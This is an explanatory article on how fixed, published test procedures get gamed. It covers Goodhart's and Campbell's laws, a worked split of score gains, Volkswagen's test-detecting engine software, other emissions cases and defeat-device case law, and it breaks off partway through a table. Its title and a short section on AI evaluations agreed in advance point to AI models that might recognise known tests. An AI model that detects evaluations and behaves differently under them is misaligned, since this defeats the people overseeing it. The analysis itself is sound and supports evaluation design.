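# How known test procedures get gamed: diesel emissions, fuel economy, school tests and what they imply for AI evaluations agreed in advance

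## What is a fixed test procedure, and what counts as gaming it?

A test procedure is a set of written rules for carrying out a test, covering the conditions, the sequence of steps, the tolerances and the pass mark. Regulators and examining bodies usually settle and publish these rules in advance, so those being tested know what to expect. Gaming a test means raising the result without improving the quality the test is meant to measure, or while improving it much less. It may be legal or illegal. Three well-documented examples are Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the laboratory emissions test; European fuel-consumption figures, which fell faster in the laboratory than on the road; and high-stakes school tests in the United States, where scores rose more than pupils' knowledge did. AI developers face a similar problem when they agree with a reviewer on the tests for a model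 they have not yet finished.

### Why regulators fix and publish tests

Authorities cannot test every car, so European authorities test samples through a system called type approval. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, meaning a group of vehicles that share certain listed features, meets the technical and administrative requirements. The authority can designate an outside laboratory to carry out the tests. The manufacturer then issues a certificate declaring that the cars it produces conform to the approved type, which allows them to be sold on the basis of tests on a few vehicles.

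The main test for exhaust emissions and fuel use takes place indoors. A chassis dynamometer holds the car in place while its drive wheels turn rollers against a varying resistance. A driver follows a test cycle, a fixed schedule of speeds over time, while instruments analyse the exhaust. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, describes the American FTP-75 cycle, which lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km at an average of about 34 km/h. It imitates a city route with frequent stops and includes both a cold and a hot start. The protocol also fixes the laboratory temperature and the condition of the vehicle. At the end, the tester compares the readings with the legal limits.

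The rules are this strict because two people who test the same car should get the same result. On an open road, traffic, weather and driving style would all affect it. The United Nations' *Global technical regulation No. 15* (2014) established the WLTP, the laboratory procedure that replaced Europe's older NEDC test from 2017. The regulation's stated purpose is to determine emissions and fuel consumption "in a repeatable and reproducible manner".

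Fixed conditions also put competitors on the same footing, and the European Union counts fair competition among the main goals of type approval, along with harmonisation and a working internal market. Car makers have reason to want a common procedure because they sell in many countries, and a different procedure in each one means extra design work and paperwork.

Contag and colleagues point out that an independent party can repeat an emissions test fairly and transparently because the speed profile and other conditions are public. They add that a manufacturer who knows the precise conditions can also make a car behave differently under them, a practice nicknamed "cycle beating".

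### Every test is a sample

A car's laboratory emissions figure matters because it represents emissions on millions of journeys that no one will measure. The engineers who built the WLTP cycle therefore based it on real driving. They collected driving data from the participating countries and weighted it by each region's share of the world's mileage. They cut the recordings into idling periods and "short trips", the stretches of driving between two idling periods, and recombined the pieces at random into a large number of draft cycles. They picked the draft that best matched certain dynamic properties of the whole database, then adjusted it, partly to make it more representative and partly so that ordinary cars could follow it.

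The result is a single schedule that represents an enormous variety of driving. The European Environment Agency describes the WLTP as a test that should represent real driving and also give comparable results between vehicles, but these aims can conflict. Outdoor temperatures vary widely around the world, while a comparable test needs everyone to use the same one. A schedule can also become outdated. The European Union introduced the WLTP after concluding that fuel and CO2 figures from the NEDC no longer reflected real-world emissions.

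School examinations have the same structure. An examiner with two hours cannot ask about everything in a syllabus, so the exam covers only a sample of it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a critique of claims about machine intelligence, similarly treats a static AI benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) as a fixed sample from a fixed distribution. A high score is evidence of how the model performs on that distribution, but it cannot by itself show how the model will perform once the distribution shifts.

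Sampling is a good way to learn about something large, as long as the sampled part continues to resemble the rest. If a pollster announced in advance which thousand voters she would phone, the campaigns would visit those voters, and she would soon learn little from her poll about anyone else in the country.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists gave this problem its usual names in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated his law in a paper for a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference. In the original wording, reproduced in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart called the remark a "jocular footnote" and recalled it without the words "tend to".

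The regularity he had in mind was the demand for money, meaning the relation between how much money people hold, their incomes and interest rates. He had helped to estimate it for Britain in 1970, and it looked stable. The Bank of England used that finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, since a stable relation would let it steer the money supply through interest rates alone. The new system began in 1971, and within two years the broad money supply, which includes interest-bearing deposits, was growing far faster than the estimated relation predicted. Goodhart attributes much of this to the change of system, because banks were now free to compete and offered much better interest on deposits. Narrow money kept to its old pattern for the time being. He also noticed that in other countries the relation almost always broke down worst for whichever definition of money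 the central bank had chosen as its guide. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, the conference paper as republished in a 1984 collection, Goodhart (1984) sums up the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", was written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart later referred to her phrasing in an encyclopedia entry on his law, according to *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

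The two sentences make different claims. Goodhart wrote about a government using a relation between economic quantities to steer the economy. Nobody in his example was being tested, and the banks were pursuing customers and had no particular stake in the Bank of England's money figure. Strathern wrote about institutions under scrutiny, whose members respond to being scored, which is much closer to gaming. Goodhart's original was also more cautious, since a regularity that "tends" to collapse may sometimes survive. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that the name now covers several distinct failures, so citing "Goodhart's law" does not by itself explain what went wrong.

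Campbell's law fits testing better. The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1976 that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the social processes it is meant to monitor. The second claim goes further than either version of Goodhart's law, because it covers damage to the thing measured as well as to the measurement.

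One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, where private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator caught them teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. The contractors replied, correctly, that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Campbell thought that achievement tests may be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose that value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

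Campbell described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", and Goodhart offered a striking pattern and a remark he meant as a joke. Neither gave a way to work out how much of a particular improvement is real.

### Splitting a gain in two

A simple piece of bookkeeping does that job:

observed gain = general gain + test-specific gain

The general gain is the improvement in the quality the test is meant to measure, and the test-specific gain is the part of the score increase that disappears when someone measures the same quality another way.

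Suppose a school subject has 100 topics, but the exam always covers the same 20, and everyone knows which. A pupil knows 10 of the tested topics and 40 of the other 80. The pupil scores 50% and knows 50% of the whole subject, so the test represents the pupil's knowledge accurately. The pupil then learns the 10 missing tested topics and nothing else. The score doubles to 100%, but knowledge of the subject rises only from 50% to 60%. Of the 50-percentage-point gain in the score, 10 points reflect greater knowledge of the subject as a whole and 40 are specific to the test.

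The table sets this pupil beside two others who start from the same place.

| What the pupil does | Tested topics known (of 20) | Other topics known (of 80) | Test score | Knowledge of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% |
| Learns the 10 missing tested topics | 20 | 40 | 100% | 60% |
| Learns 10 topics spread evenly over the subject | 12 | 48 | 60% | 60% |
| Learns the 10 missing tested topics, forgets 10 others | 20 | 30 | 100% | 50% |

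The pupil who aimed at the test and the pupil who studied evenly learned the same amount and now know equally much, but their scores differ by 40 points. Neither pupil's education has suffered so far, but we can no longer infer how much they know from their scores. The last row is worse, and is the case Campbell worried about, because the time spent on tested topics was taken from something else. The whole 50-point gain there is test-specific.

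The general share of the gain also depends on how much of the subject the test covers. When all the new learning falls on tested topics, the two shares are equal, here 20 topics out of 100, or one fifth. If the examination covered 50 topics known in advance and the pupil started with half of them, learning 10 more would raise the score from 50% to 70% and knowledge of the whole subject from 50% to 60%, so half of the gain would be general.

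Nobody can count the topics a real pupil knows, so the split has to come from an audit test, which is a second measure of the same quality that the tested party had little reason or chance to prepare for. The pupil in the second row would score about 60% on a random draw from all 100 topics. An audit that leaves out the tested material overstates the gaming. A draw from only the 80 untested topics, for example, would give 50%, the same as before, and wrongly suggest that the pupil had learned nothing.

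### Four ways to game a test

The arithmetic treats all test-specific gains alike, whatever produced them. The conduct behind them varies a good deal, and so does its legal status.

One way to game a test is to recognise it and change behaviour while it lasts. Volkswagen's engine software did this, as do cooks who clean the kitchen only when the inspector arrives. The improvement is real but ends with the test. For vehicle emissions this is usually illegal. American rules prohibit, with some exceptions, a "defeat device" that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, though lawyers dispute exactly where the boundary lies. Other fields may have no rule against it.

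A manufacturer can exploit slack in how a test is prepared without hidden software or any means of detecting the test. Every procedure has tolerances, because no laboratory can hold a temperature or a speed exactly. The drafters of the WLTP set theirs wider than the best laboratories needed, so that facilities without the newest equipment could also run the test. A manufacturer can set each condition at the favourable end of its permitted range, and many small advantages add up. This is usually legal if every setting stays within the written limits. The European Union accepts that the WLTP needs some tolerance, but says that nobody should exploit it to obtain different results, and provides for a calculation to correct for it.

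The pupil in the example concentrated real effort on what was tested. An engineer does the same by making an engine efficient at the speeds in the test cycle and paying less attention to other speeds. Campbell found that staff at an employment office who were rated by the number of people they placed in jobs worked on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. Concentrating effort in this way is nearly always legal, and it is often what the tester wanted, since a test that covers the important things directs effort towards them. The Texarkana contractors were a borderline case. Most people thought that teaching the actual test items was scandalous, but when Campbell wrote, people still debated whether a tutor might drill pupils on similar items from other tests.

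Falsifying results means reporting something that did not happen, as when a teacher corrects pupils' answer sheets or a technician enters a reading that no instrument produced. Campbell's example was police officers who, under pressure to solve a higher proportion of crimes, recorded some complaints only if they had solved them. Falsification usually breaks a law, a contract or a professional rule. Unlike the other three, it needs no advance knowledge of the test's content. A teacher can alter answers to questions she first saw that morning, so keeping the questions secret does little to stop her.

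### The equivalent terms in AI

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. A pre-agreed evaluation suite is a set of these tests whose methods and thresholds the developer and a reviewer agree on before the model is finished. The results can form part of the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

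## How did Volkswagen's cars recognise the emissions test?

For at least six years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with engine software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls in full during a test and turned them down on the road. Volkswagen admitted this in September 2015, but few technical details were public until Contag and colleagues recovered them from the code.

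### What it costs to clean diesel exhaust

In a petrol engine, fuel and air mix before they enter the cylinder. A diesel engine compresses the air first and then injects the fuel, which ignites before the two have mixed evenly. Some of the fuel burns incompletely and turns to soot. Diesel exhaust also contains nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases that regulators limit separately. Engineers can reduce NOx in several ways, but each makes the car worse in some other respect.

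Exhaust gas recirculation feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine's air intake, which cuts NOx considerably but increases soot. A particulate filter catches the soot, and as it fills, the engine has to work harder to push exhaust through it. About every 500 km the engine must burn the filter clean, which takes 10 to 15 minutes and needs exhaust temperatures that city driving may never produce. More recirculation therefore wears the filter out sooner. New York's attorney general alleged in a lawsuit that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles under normal load, when the company had to meet a standard of 120,000.

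A storage catalyst traps NOx instead, but it fills up within 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then has to purge it by running on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses extra fuel and makes more soot. Larger diesels, usually three litres and above, tend to inject urea into the exhaust to break the NOx down. This works better than a storage catalyst, but it is more complicated and the urea tank needs regular refilling.

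A manufacturer can accept these drawbacks or design around them. Volkswagen accepted them mainly during official tests, which last about half an hour at most. That is too short to wear out a filter or empty a tank.

### From engine start to the switch

The code ran on the engine control unit, a small computer that uses readings from the car's sensors to adjust the fuel injectors and air valves. All the Volkswagens in the scandal had a Bosch unit called the EDC17. Bosch built the unit and wrote its software, and car makers adapted it to each model by choosing numerical settings. Contag and colleagues found no sign that car makers had written any of the code, but found what they call strong evidence that Bosch created the defeat device and that Volkswagen then enabled it.

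They divide any such device into two parts, "monitor" and "modify". The first checks whether current conditions rule out an emissions test. If so, the second changes how the engine runs.

Bosch's documents call the monitor the "customer-specific acoustic condition", the customer being Volkswagen. The name probably reflects an earlier purpose, since the function at first affected only fuel injection, which influences how loudly a diesel engine knocks. According to UC San Diego's announcement of the study, *Researchers find computer code that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests* (2017), the label had become a euphemism by the time the function was recognising test cycles.

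When the engine started, the software compared the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the atmospheric pressure with stored limits. If all four readings were within the limits, the car started in test mode. Otherwise it ran in road mode. In one version of the software, each temperature could be anywhere from −50 to 140 °C, and the pressure only had to reach 795 hectopascals, roughly the air pressure 2,000 metres above sea level. Outside high mountains, nearly every journey must have begun in test mode.

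The software then monitored the journey for reasons to leave test mode. Early versions used simple limits, such as the time since the driver had first pressed the accelerator past a certain point, or the number of engine revolutions. A much more precise check first appears in a document from May 2007. Because the official speed schedules are public, anyone can calculate how far a car following one of them should have travelled at each moment. The software stored this information as pairs of curves, with one curve giving the shortest acceptable distance over time and the other the longest.

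Suppose the curves for one test cycle allow between 2 and 3 km after five minutes (the numbers are invented). A car that has covered 2.5 km by then could still be following that cycle, but if it has covered 4 km, the software crosses the cycle off for the rest of the journey, even if the car later slows down and returns to the permitted range. Once the software has crossed off every cycle on its list, it sets the variable to 0 and the car enters road mode.

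That list grew over time, and so did the number of engine systems that depended on the result. The table gives examples from the Bosch documents, which cover several versions of the control unit.

| Date of document | Pairs of curves | Engine systems using the result |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | None | Fuel injection, fuel rail |
| May 2007 | 5 | Fuel injection |
| February 2008 | 5 | Fuel injection, air control (which governs exhaust gas recirculation), particulate filter |
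| January 2009 | 7 | Nine systems, including fuel injection and air control |

Later software had ten pairs of curves. Some followed an official cycle closely, including one for the FTP-75, the American city cycle. Others were much looser, and one was wide enough to fit ten different test cycles. Such wide curves also fit more ordinary journeys, so Volkswagen used the steering wheel to tell tests and journeys apart, since a driver has no reason to steer a car on rollers. For three of the ten pairs, the software ruled out a test if the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees from centre for a full second.

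Contag and colleagues found this steering check in only four copies of the software, all for the Passat and apparently released on 3 December 2014, when California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions. The curves in at least one of these copies also fit the WLTP, which Europe did not introduce until 2017. Volkswagen may have prepared for the new test, or it may simply have drawn the curves wide enough to include it.

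Many parts of the engine software read the variable and used one of two sets of numbers, depending on its value. For example, one module adjusted the amount of fuel in the small injections before the main one, using a fixed correction in test mode and one calculated from the engine's speed in road mode. Another module could use the variable to change how much fresh air the engine drew in, and with it the amount of recirculated exhaust. The car could run on two complete calibrations, and a driver had no obvious way of knowing which was active.

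### Why the detector could afford mistakes

If the detector mistakes an ordinary journey for a test, the car runs clean for longer than the manufacturer intended, using some extra fuel and producing some extra soot. The opposite error is mistaking a test for an ordinary journey, which may cause the car to exceed the legal limit during an official test. Volkswagen avoided this second error by keeping the car in test mode until it did something that no cycle on the list allowed, so the software only had to detect that a test was not under way.

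This made the engineering much easier. A slow trip across town might stay between one pair of curves, and the car would run clean for the whole trip. That mattered little to Volkswagen as long as it did not happen too often.

When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017, it agreed to a statement of facts that describes hardware failures in customers' cars from about 2012. Its engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, where the exhaust system evidently could not withstand the added stress of the cleaner calibration for long. They added the steering check so that cars would leave test mode sooner.

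### How common was the code?

Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff to find out how widely Volkswagen had used the device. It searches a firmware image, a complete copy of the software from one control unit, for code that looks up two curves at the same point in time and checks whether the distance driven lies between them. It then extracts the curves and compares them with published test cycles, after converting the cycles' speeds into distances.

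A cycle counts as a match if it stays between the curves for the first 90% of its length. The researchers ignored the last 10% because some of the checks ended the match shortly before the cycle finished, when switching to road mode would probably have had little effect on the test result. Volkswagen seems to have seen some advantage in leaving the clean setting early, even this late in the test.

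They ran the program on 963 images and got a result for 924 (the paper's introduction gives 926). The program flagged a potential defeat device in 406 images, or 44%. In 73 of these, every pair of curves contained values that no journey could satisfy, which disabled the check. The other 333 had at least one working pair. The researchers also traced the variable's effect on exhaust gas recirculation and confirmed in 247 images that it influenced the engine's settings. They did not trace its effect on other systems in the same way, so more of the 406 may have had a working device.

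The 44% is a share of the files collected, so it doesn't measure what share of Volkswagen's cars had the code. Most of the files came from a website that Volkswagen runs for repair shops, and others came from enthusiasts who modify engine software to improve performance. The researchers matched the files to car models using the websites of spare-parts dealers, who warn that their information may contain errors.

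The Bosch documents also came from tuners' websites. They carry Bosch's copyright notice, but the researchers could not be certain they were authentic. The researchers checked that important parts of the documents, including the acoustic condition, matched the code in the firmware. This match is much better evidence of authenticity than the copyright notice, especially as Volkswagen itself had supplied so many of the firmware images.

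Some of the flagged images date from as late as October 2016, a year after Volkswagen's admission, which is another reason to treat the defeat devices in them as only "potential". CurveDiff examines code without running an engine, so finding the curves in a file does not show that a car running it still polluted more on the road. It could also miss other kinds of defeat device, because it looks only for checks on distance and time.

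### Cadillacs, lorries and a Fiat with a timer

Manufacturers had used far simpler signals before. In Cadillacs built between 1991 and 1995, General Motors used the air conditioning as the signal. Emissions tests were then run with it off, so a car with it on could not be undergoing a test. When it was on, the engine received a richer mixture of fuel and air, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide above the legal limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars. Like Volkswagen's detector, this one could harmlessly misclassify ordinary driving as a test, since a Cadillac driven with the air conditioning off still ran on the cleaner mixture.

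In a much larger case, seven manufacturers of lorry engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, settled with the US government in October 1998 over 1.3 million heavy-duty diesels. The government alleged that their software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving, which saved fuel but raised NOx to as much as three times the limit. The official engine test included little driving of this kind. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83.4 million in penalties and to spend much more on cleaner engines and related projects, but did not admit breaking the law.

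The makers of the lorry engines only had to know which driving conditions the test left out, so the engines did not need to recognise a specific test. This is close to designing an engine around a test cycle, which is legal, and how lawyers distinguish the two has mattered a great deal in later cases.

Contag and colleagues found another simple method in the Fiat 500X, a European diesel with the same type of Bosch control unit. Its software had two sets of rules for purging the NOx storage catalyst, which the documents label "homologation" (another word for type approval) and "real driving". The homologation rules could start a purge only in the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes 40 seconds) after the engine started, and only until the car had used 1.3 litres of fuel. Once either limit was passed, only the real-driving rules applied, and the catalyst purged less often. Europe's NEDC test lasts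 just under 20 minutes, so it ends before the time limit.

There is less evidence on the Fiat than on Volkswagen. It comes from one document and one firmware image. A tuning site sold the image to the researchers as unmodified, though the main findings agree with tests by Germany's motor vehicle authority. In February 2016 Fiat Chrysler said that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A week later the German environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe accused the company of exceeding the limits with the 500X. Fiat Chrysler had not acknowledged a defeat device by the time the study appeared.

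Volkswagen's curves were more elaborate than a timer, but they gave the manufacturer an advantage by keeping the car in road mode for longer. The Fiat's cleaner rules remained available for the first 26 minutes of every journey, and many journeys are shorter than that. Volkswagen's software could rule out a test as soon as the driver went too fast or too slowly to match any of the stored test cycles. Because the curves were specific to the published tests, a tester who drove differently would have had a good chance of switching the car into road mode.

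### Why another official test would not have helped

Repeating the official test in a second laboratory could not have exposed Volkswagen. Scientists usually check a measurement by repeating it, which can reveal a faulty instrument or a careless operator. But any laboratory that followed the official schedule correctly kept the car between the curves, and so kept the engine in test mode. Repeated tests would have agreed with one another and still understated the car's emissions on the road.

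The strict rules that make an official test repeatable therefore helped Volkswagen. Its cars did emit little NOx on the rollers, so better instruments at the tailpipe would only have measured the same low emissions more precisely. Kirill Levchenko, who led the work at UC San Diego, said in the university's announcement that "dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore."

The tests that exposed the device were meant to compare diesels sold in the United States with those sold in Europe, which were known to emit far more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, expected diesels sold under the stricter American limits to do better. To check, it commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars on the road.

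The university had long experience with portable emissions measurement, which uses gas analysers small enough to travel in the vehicle and draw exhaust from its tailpipe. Some of that experience came from measuring lorries' emissions in use, work that the settlements in the lorry case had paid for. For the ICCT, the engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta with a storage catalyst, and a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 that used urea. They drove five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, which included motorways, city streets and hills. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

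They published the results in May 2014. Averaged over each route, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American NOx limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW generally stayed at or below the limit, except on the hilly rural route. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test on rollers in the California regulator's laboratory.

The study tested only three cars and did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating. Some of the excess might have had an innocent cause, since driving on a road differs from a laboratory test in many ways. But the BMW X5 was driven over the same kinds of route with the same type of equipment, which made it hard to blame the roads or the method. Its results also showed that a diesel with current technology could come close to the limit in ordinary driving, though it was a larger and more expensive car.

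The California Air Resources Board, the state's emissions regulator, took the matter up with the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a voluntary recall to update the software. The board tested updated cars in May 2015 and found that their emissions on the road were still too high.

The board's engineers also put a car back on the rollers and drove one section of the official cycle over and over. NOx rose as the test went on. Repeating the section meant that the overall sequence of speeds no longer matched the standard test. Regulators could therefore have found signs of the device in an ordinary laboratory by departing from the published schedule.

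None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for these results. Road tests had raised the suspicion and a modified laboratory test had strengthened it, but the two regulators got a satisfactory explanation only by refusing to approve the company's 2016 diesel models without one. In early September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a defeat device, and the EPA issued its formal notice of violation on 18 September. Researchers read the code in detail afterwards, when they already knew what sort of thing to look for.

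### The cost to Volkswagen and the trials in Germany

Volkswagen admitted installing the software in 11 million diesel vehicles, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a 2026 report in a Norwegian engineering magazine. In road mode, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the NOx that American rules allowed, but emissions could vary a lot even for one car, as the Passat's results on the Californian routes show.

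Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Volkswagen has paid more than €32 billion in fines and compensation so far, most of it in the United States. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, lost his job over the affair. American and German courts have sentenced former employees to prison, but the German courts have not yet settled who is criminally responsible for the scheme.

Most of the larger German cases are before the regional court in Braunschweig, near Volkswagen's headquarters. The first trial opened in September 2021 and lasted almost four years. In 2025 the court found four former managers guilty of fraud. It sentenced two to several years in prison and gave the other two suspended sentences. The convictions are not final because an appeal is pending.

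Winterkorn's trial began in September 2024 and stopped after a few days of hearings, when he had an accident. The court has since suspended the case because he is unfit to stand trial, and it is unclear whether it will resume. He denies any criminal responsibility. *VW-Dieselskandal*, the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung's account of the proceedings as of November 2026, reports these details and describes how several other cases ended without a verdict. Prosecutors accused eleven people in the fourth large trial but dropped the cases against eight of them in return for payments.

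The fifth and last of these trials opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them, among other things, of knowing about the illegal device and failing to stop the cars from being made and sold. They say more than nine million vehicles were involved. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* reports that four trials are now running in parallel and that the court has scheduled hearings in the newest one until December 2028, more than thirteen years after the EPA's notice.

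## Where does the law draw the line between a defeat device and ordinary tuning?

Every modern diesel engine adjusts its pollution controls to temperature, speed and load, often for reasons unrelated to passing a test. A law against defeat devices has to separate those adjustments from cheating. The United States and the European Union use nearly the same words to do this, but judges disagree about what the words mean. The EU's highest court looks at how a device affects emissions on the road, but the High Court in London decided in July 2026 that a defeat device must have the purpose of performing better in the test.

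### The American and European definitions

American rules work in two steps. Section 86.1803-01 of the federal emissions regulations (40 CFR) first defines an auxiliary emission control device. This is any element of design that senses temperature, speed, gear or some other parameter in order to switch part of the emission controls on or off, or to adjust or delay it. Modern cars have many of these, and most are legal. One becomes a defeat device if it makes the emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

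- The official test procedure substantially includes the conditions in question.
- The vehicle needs the device as protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than the engine needs for starting.
- Only emergency vehicles have the device, and they need it to keep up their speed or power when responding to an emergency.

The exception for test conditions makes sense because any extra pollution under those conditions already counts against the car in the test.

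A manufacturer must also list every auxiliary device in its application for approval, describe what each one senses and controls, and explain why it is not a defeat device. The EPA can then question a doubtful trade-off before the cars go on sale. It can also act against a manufacturer for leaving a device off the list, without first proving that the device was illegal. In January 2017 the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose at least eight devices in Jeep and Ram diesels, while it was still investigating whether any of them were defeat devices.

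Article 3(10) of EU Regulation 715/2007 defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses a parameter "for the purpose of activating, modulating, delaying or deactivating" part of the emission controls, and that makes those controls less effective in normal use. Article 5(2) prohibits defeat devices, with three exceptions. The exceptions for engine starting and for test conditions match those in American law. The exception for protection is narrower than the American one, because the device must protect the engine, rather than any part of the vehicle, and must also serve "safe operation of the vehicle".

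The word "purpose" appears in the European definition, but it refers to turning the emission controls up or down. Software that reduces exhaust recirculation on cold days to protect a valve has that purpose, and so did Volkswagen's software. Neither definition mentions cheating or recognising a test.

### Temperature windows and the EU court

A temperature window is software that recirculates exhaust fully only while the air temperature is within a certain range. Outside that range it recirculates less, or not at all, and NOx rises. Manufacturers say the windows prevent deposits, which can form when the air is too cold or too hot and make the recirculation valve stick. However, the NEDC test took place at 20 to 30 °C, so a window could cover the whole test and exclude most of a northern winter.

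The leading case concerned a Volkswagen Caddy, which a company bought from an Austrian dealer in 2011. It had the same type of engine as many of the cars in the Volkswagen scandal. A software update in May 2017 introduced the temperature window. According to the buyer, the exhaust controls then worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. The buyer asked a court in Klagenfurt to cancel the sale, and that court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the regulation.

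The dealer disputed the figures, saying that the software measured the air entering the engine, which is about 5 degrees warmer than the air outside, so full recirculation continued down to an outside temperature of 10 °C. The EU judges did not examine this claim, because only the national court may find the facts in such references.

The CJEU's ruling in *GSMB Invest* (2022) applied the definition piece by piece. The software sensed temperature and altitude and reduced exhaust gas recirculation, so the remaining question was whether it did so in normal use. The dealer argued, in essence, that normal use meant the conditions of the approval test. The judges held that it meant real driving in conditions usual in the EU. Nobody disputed that temperatures below 15 °C and roads above 1,000 metres were normal there. The judges also cited a related rule requiring manufacturers to show that a car's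 NOx aftertreatment warmed up within 400 seconds of a start at −7 °C. They concluded that the temperature window was a defeat device, without asking whether the software could recognise a test or why Volkswagen had chosen those temperatures.

That left the exception for protecting the engine, which the CJEU read very narrowly. The recirculation valve, its cooler and the particulate filter are not part of the engine, so protecting them is not enough. Clogging and ageing do not count as damage, because they are foreseeable in any car. The dealer and the German government replied that a stuck valve could cause a sudden loss of power while overtaking. The judges accepted that such an immediate danger could justify a device, but only if no other technical solution existed when the authority approved the car. Avoiding high research costs or more frequent maintenance would not justify one. A device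 that operated for most of the year could never qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

The dealer had also argued that every manufacturer of diesels from that period used such windows and that Germany's motor vehicle authority considered them lawful. The EU judges addressed the effect of official approval in a later case, C-666/23, in which two buyers sued Volkswagen in Ravensburg over temperature windows. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed manufacturers to escape liability if they had made an unavoidable mistake about the law. Approval does not provide this protection, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *A vehicle manufacturer cannot be exempted from its liability* (2025), because an authority that approves a car has not necessarily confirmed the manufacturer's view that a particular device is lawful. National courts may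 limit compensation to 15% of the purchase price if this adequately covers the buyer's loss.

### The High Court's purpose test

The English litigation involves about 1.6 million claimants and many of the largest car makers. The trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and examined 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Renault, Nissan and Peugeot-Citroën. The claimants alleged that these vehicles contained roughly 40 defeat devices. They said that about seven of these detected the test, but did not allege that any was the same as Volkswagen's.

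As Lady Justice Cockerill (2026) described it in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, the claimants' case would make a device illegal even if it cut recirculation by only a fraction of a percentage point, for a moment or two, at −10 °C. She thought this would condemn all or nearly all cars of the period. Some manufacturers' arguments, on the other hand, would have let them do almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

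The High Court adopted a reading much closer to the manufacturers'. The official summary of *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) defines a defeat device as one that "senses one or more parameters of the test (including its boundary)". Its purpose, viewed objectively, must also be to make the emission controls work better in the test than in other driving. Showing that the controls worked less well on the road was not enough. The reference to the boundary extends the definition to devices that recognise conditions close to those of the test without identifying the test itself.

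This meant departing from *GSMB Invest*. English courts may take account of EU rulings made after Brexit but do not have to follow them. The law firm Clifford Chance reports in *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* that Cockerill concluded the EU ruling rested on a factual error by the Austrian court and contained material flaws in its reasoning. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers that represented several of the manufacturers, adds that she considered her court better placed to interpret the provisions because it had heard so much factual and expert evidence.

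She found two prohibited devices, in three of the 20 vehicles. One was in a 2014 Mercedes E-Class. Its software kept the engine coolant at about 70 °C, well below the 95 °C at which the thermostat would otherwise open. This delayed other software that would have reduced exhaust recirculation. The device worked only if the outside air was between 15 and 35 °C and several other readings were within limits. It also had a timer, which ran seven minutes longer than the NEDC for a start at 20 °C, but only about two minutes longer for a start at 30 °C.

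Mercedes argued that the software responded the same way to the same conditions wherever they occurred, and that it had switched on during a road test at 16 to 19 °C. Cockerill accepted that it had switched on in that test, but noted that the tests had shown it operating little outside the official cycle. Together, the temperature limits and the timer nearly matched the conditions of the official test.

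The other device, in two Peugeot-Citroën models, split the main fuel injection in two when seven conditions were met at once. This happened in the most demanding part of the NEDC's motorway section, but in road tests the device ran for only one second. Cockerill found that the device's primary purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but still held that it recognised the test, because its benefits fell so precisely within the cycle.

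She also worked out what would follow if her reading of the definition was wrong. In a later ruling in the same litigation, *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, Mr Justice Constable (2026) set out the numbers for four of the five manufacturers.

| Manufacturer | Devices alleged | Prohibited under the purpose test | Prohibited on the claimants' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | 10 | 1 | 1 |
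| Peugeot-Citroën | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Renault | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Nissan | 8 | 0 | 4 |

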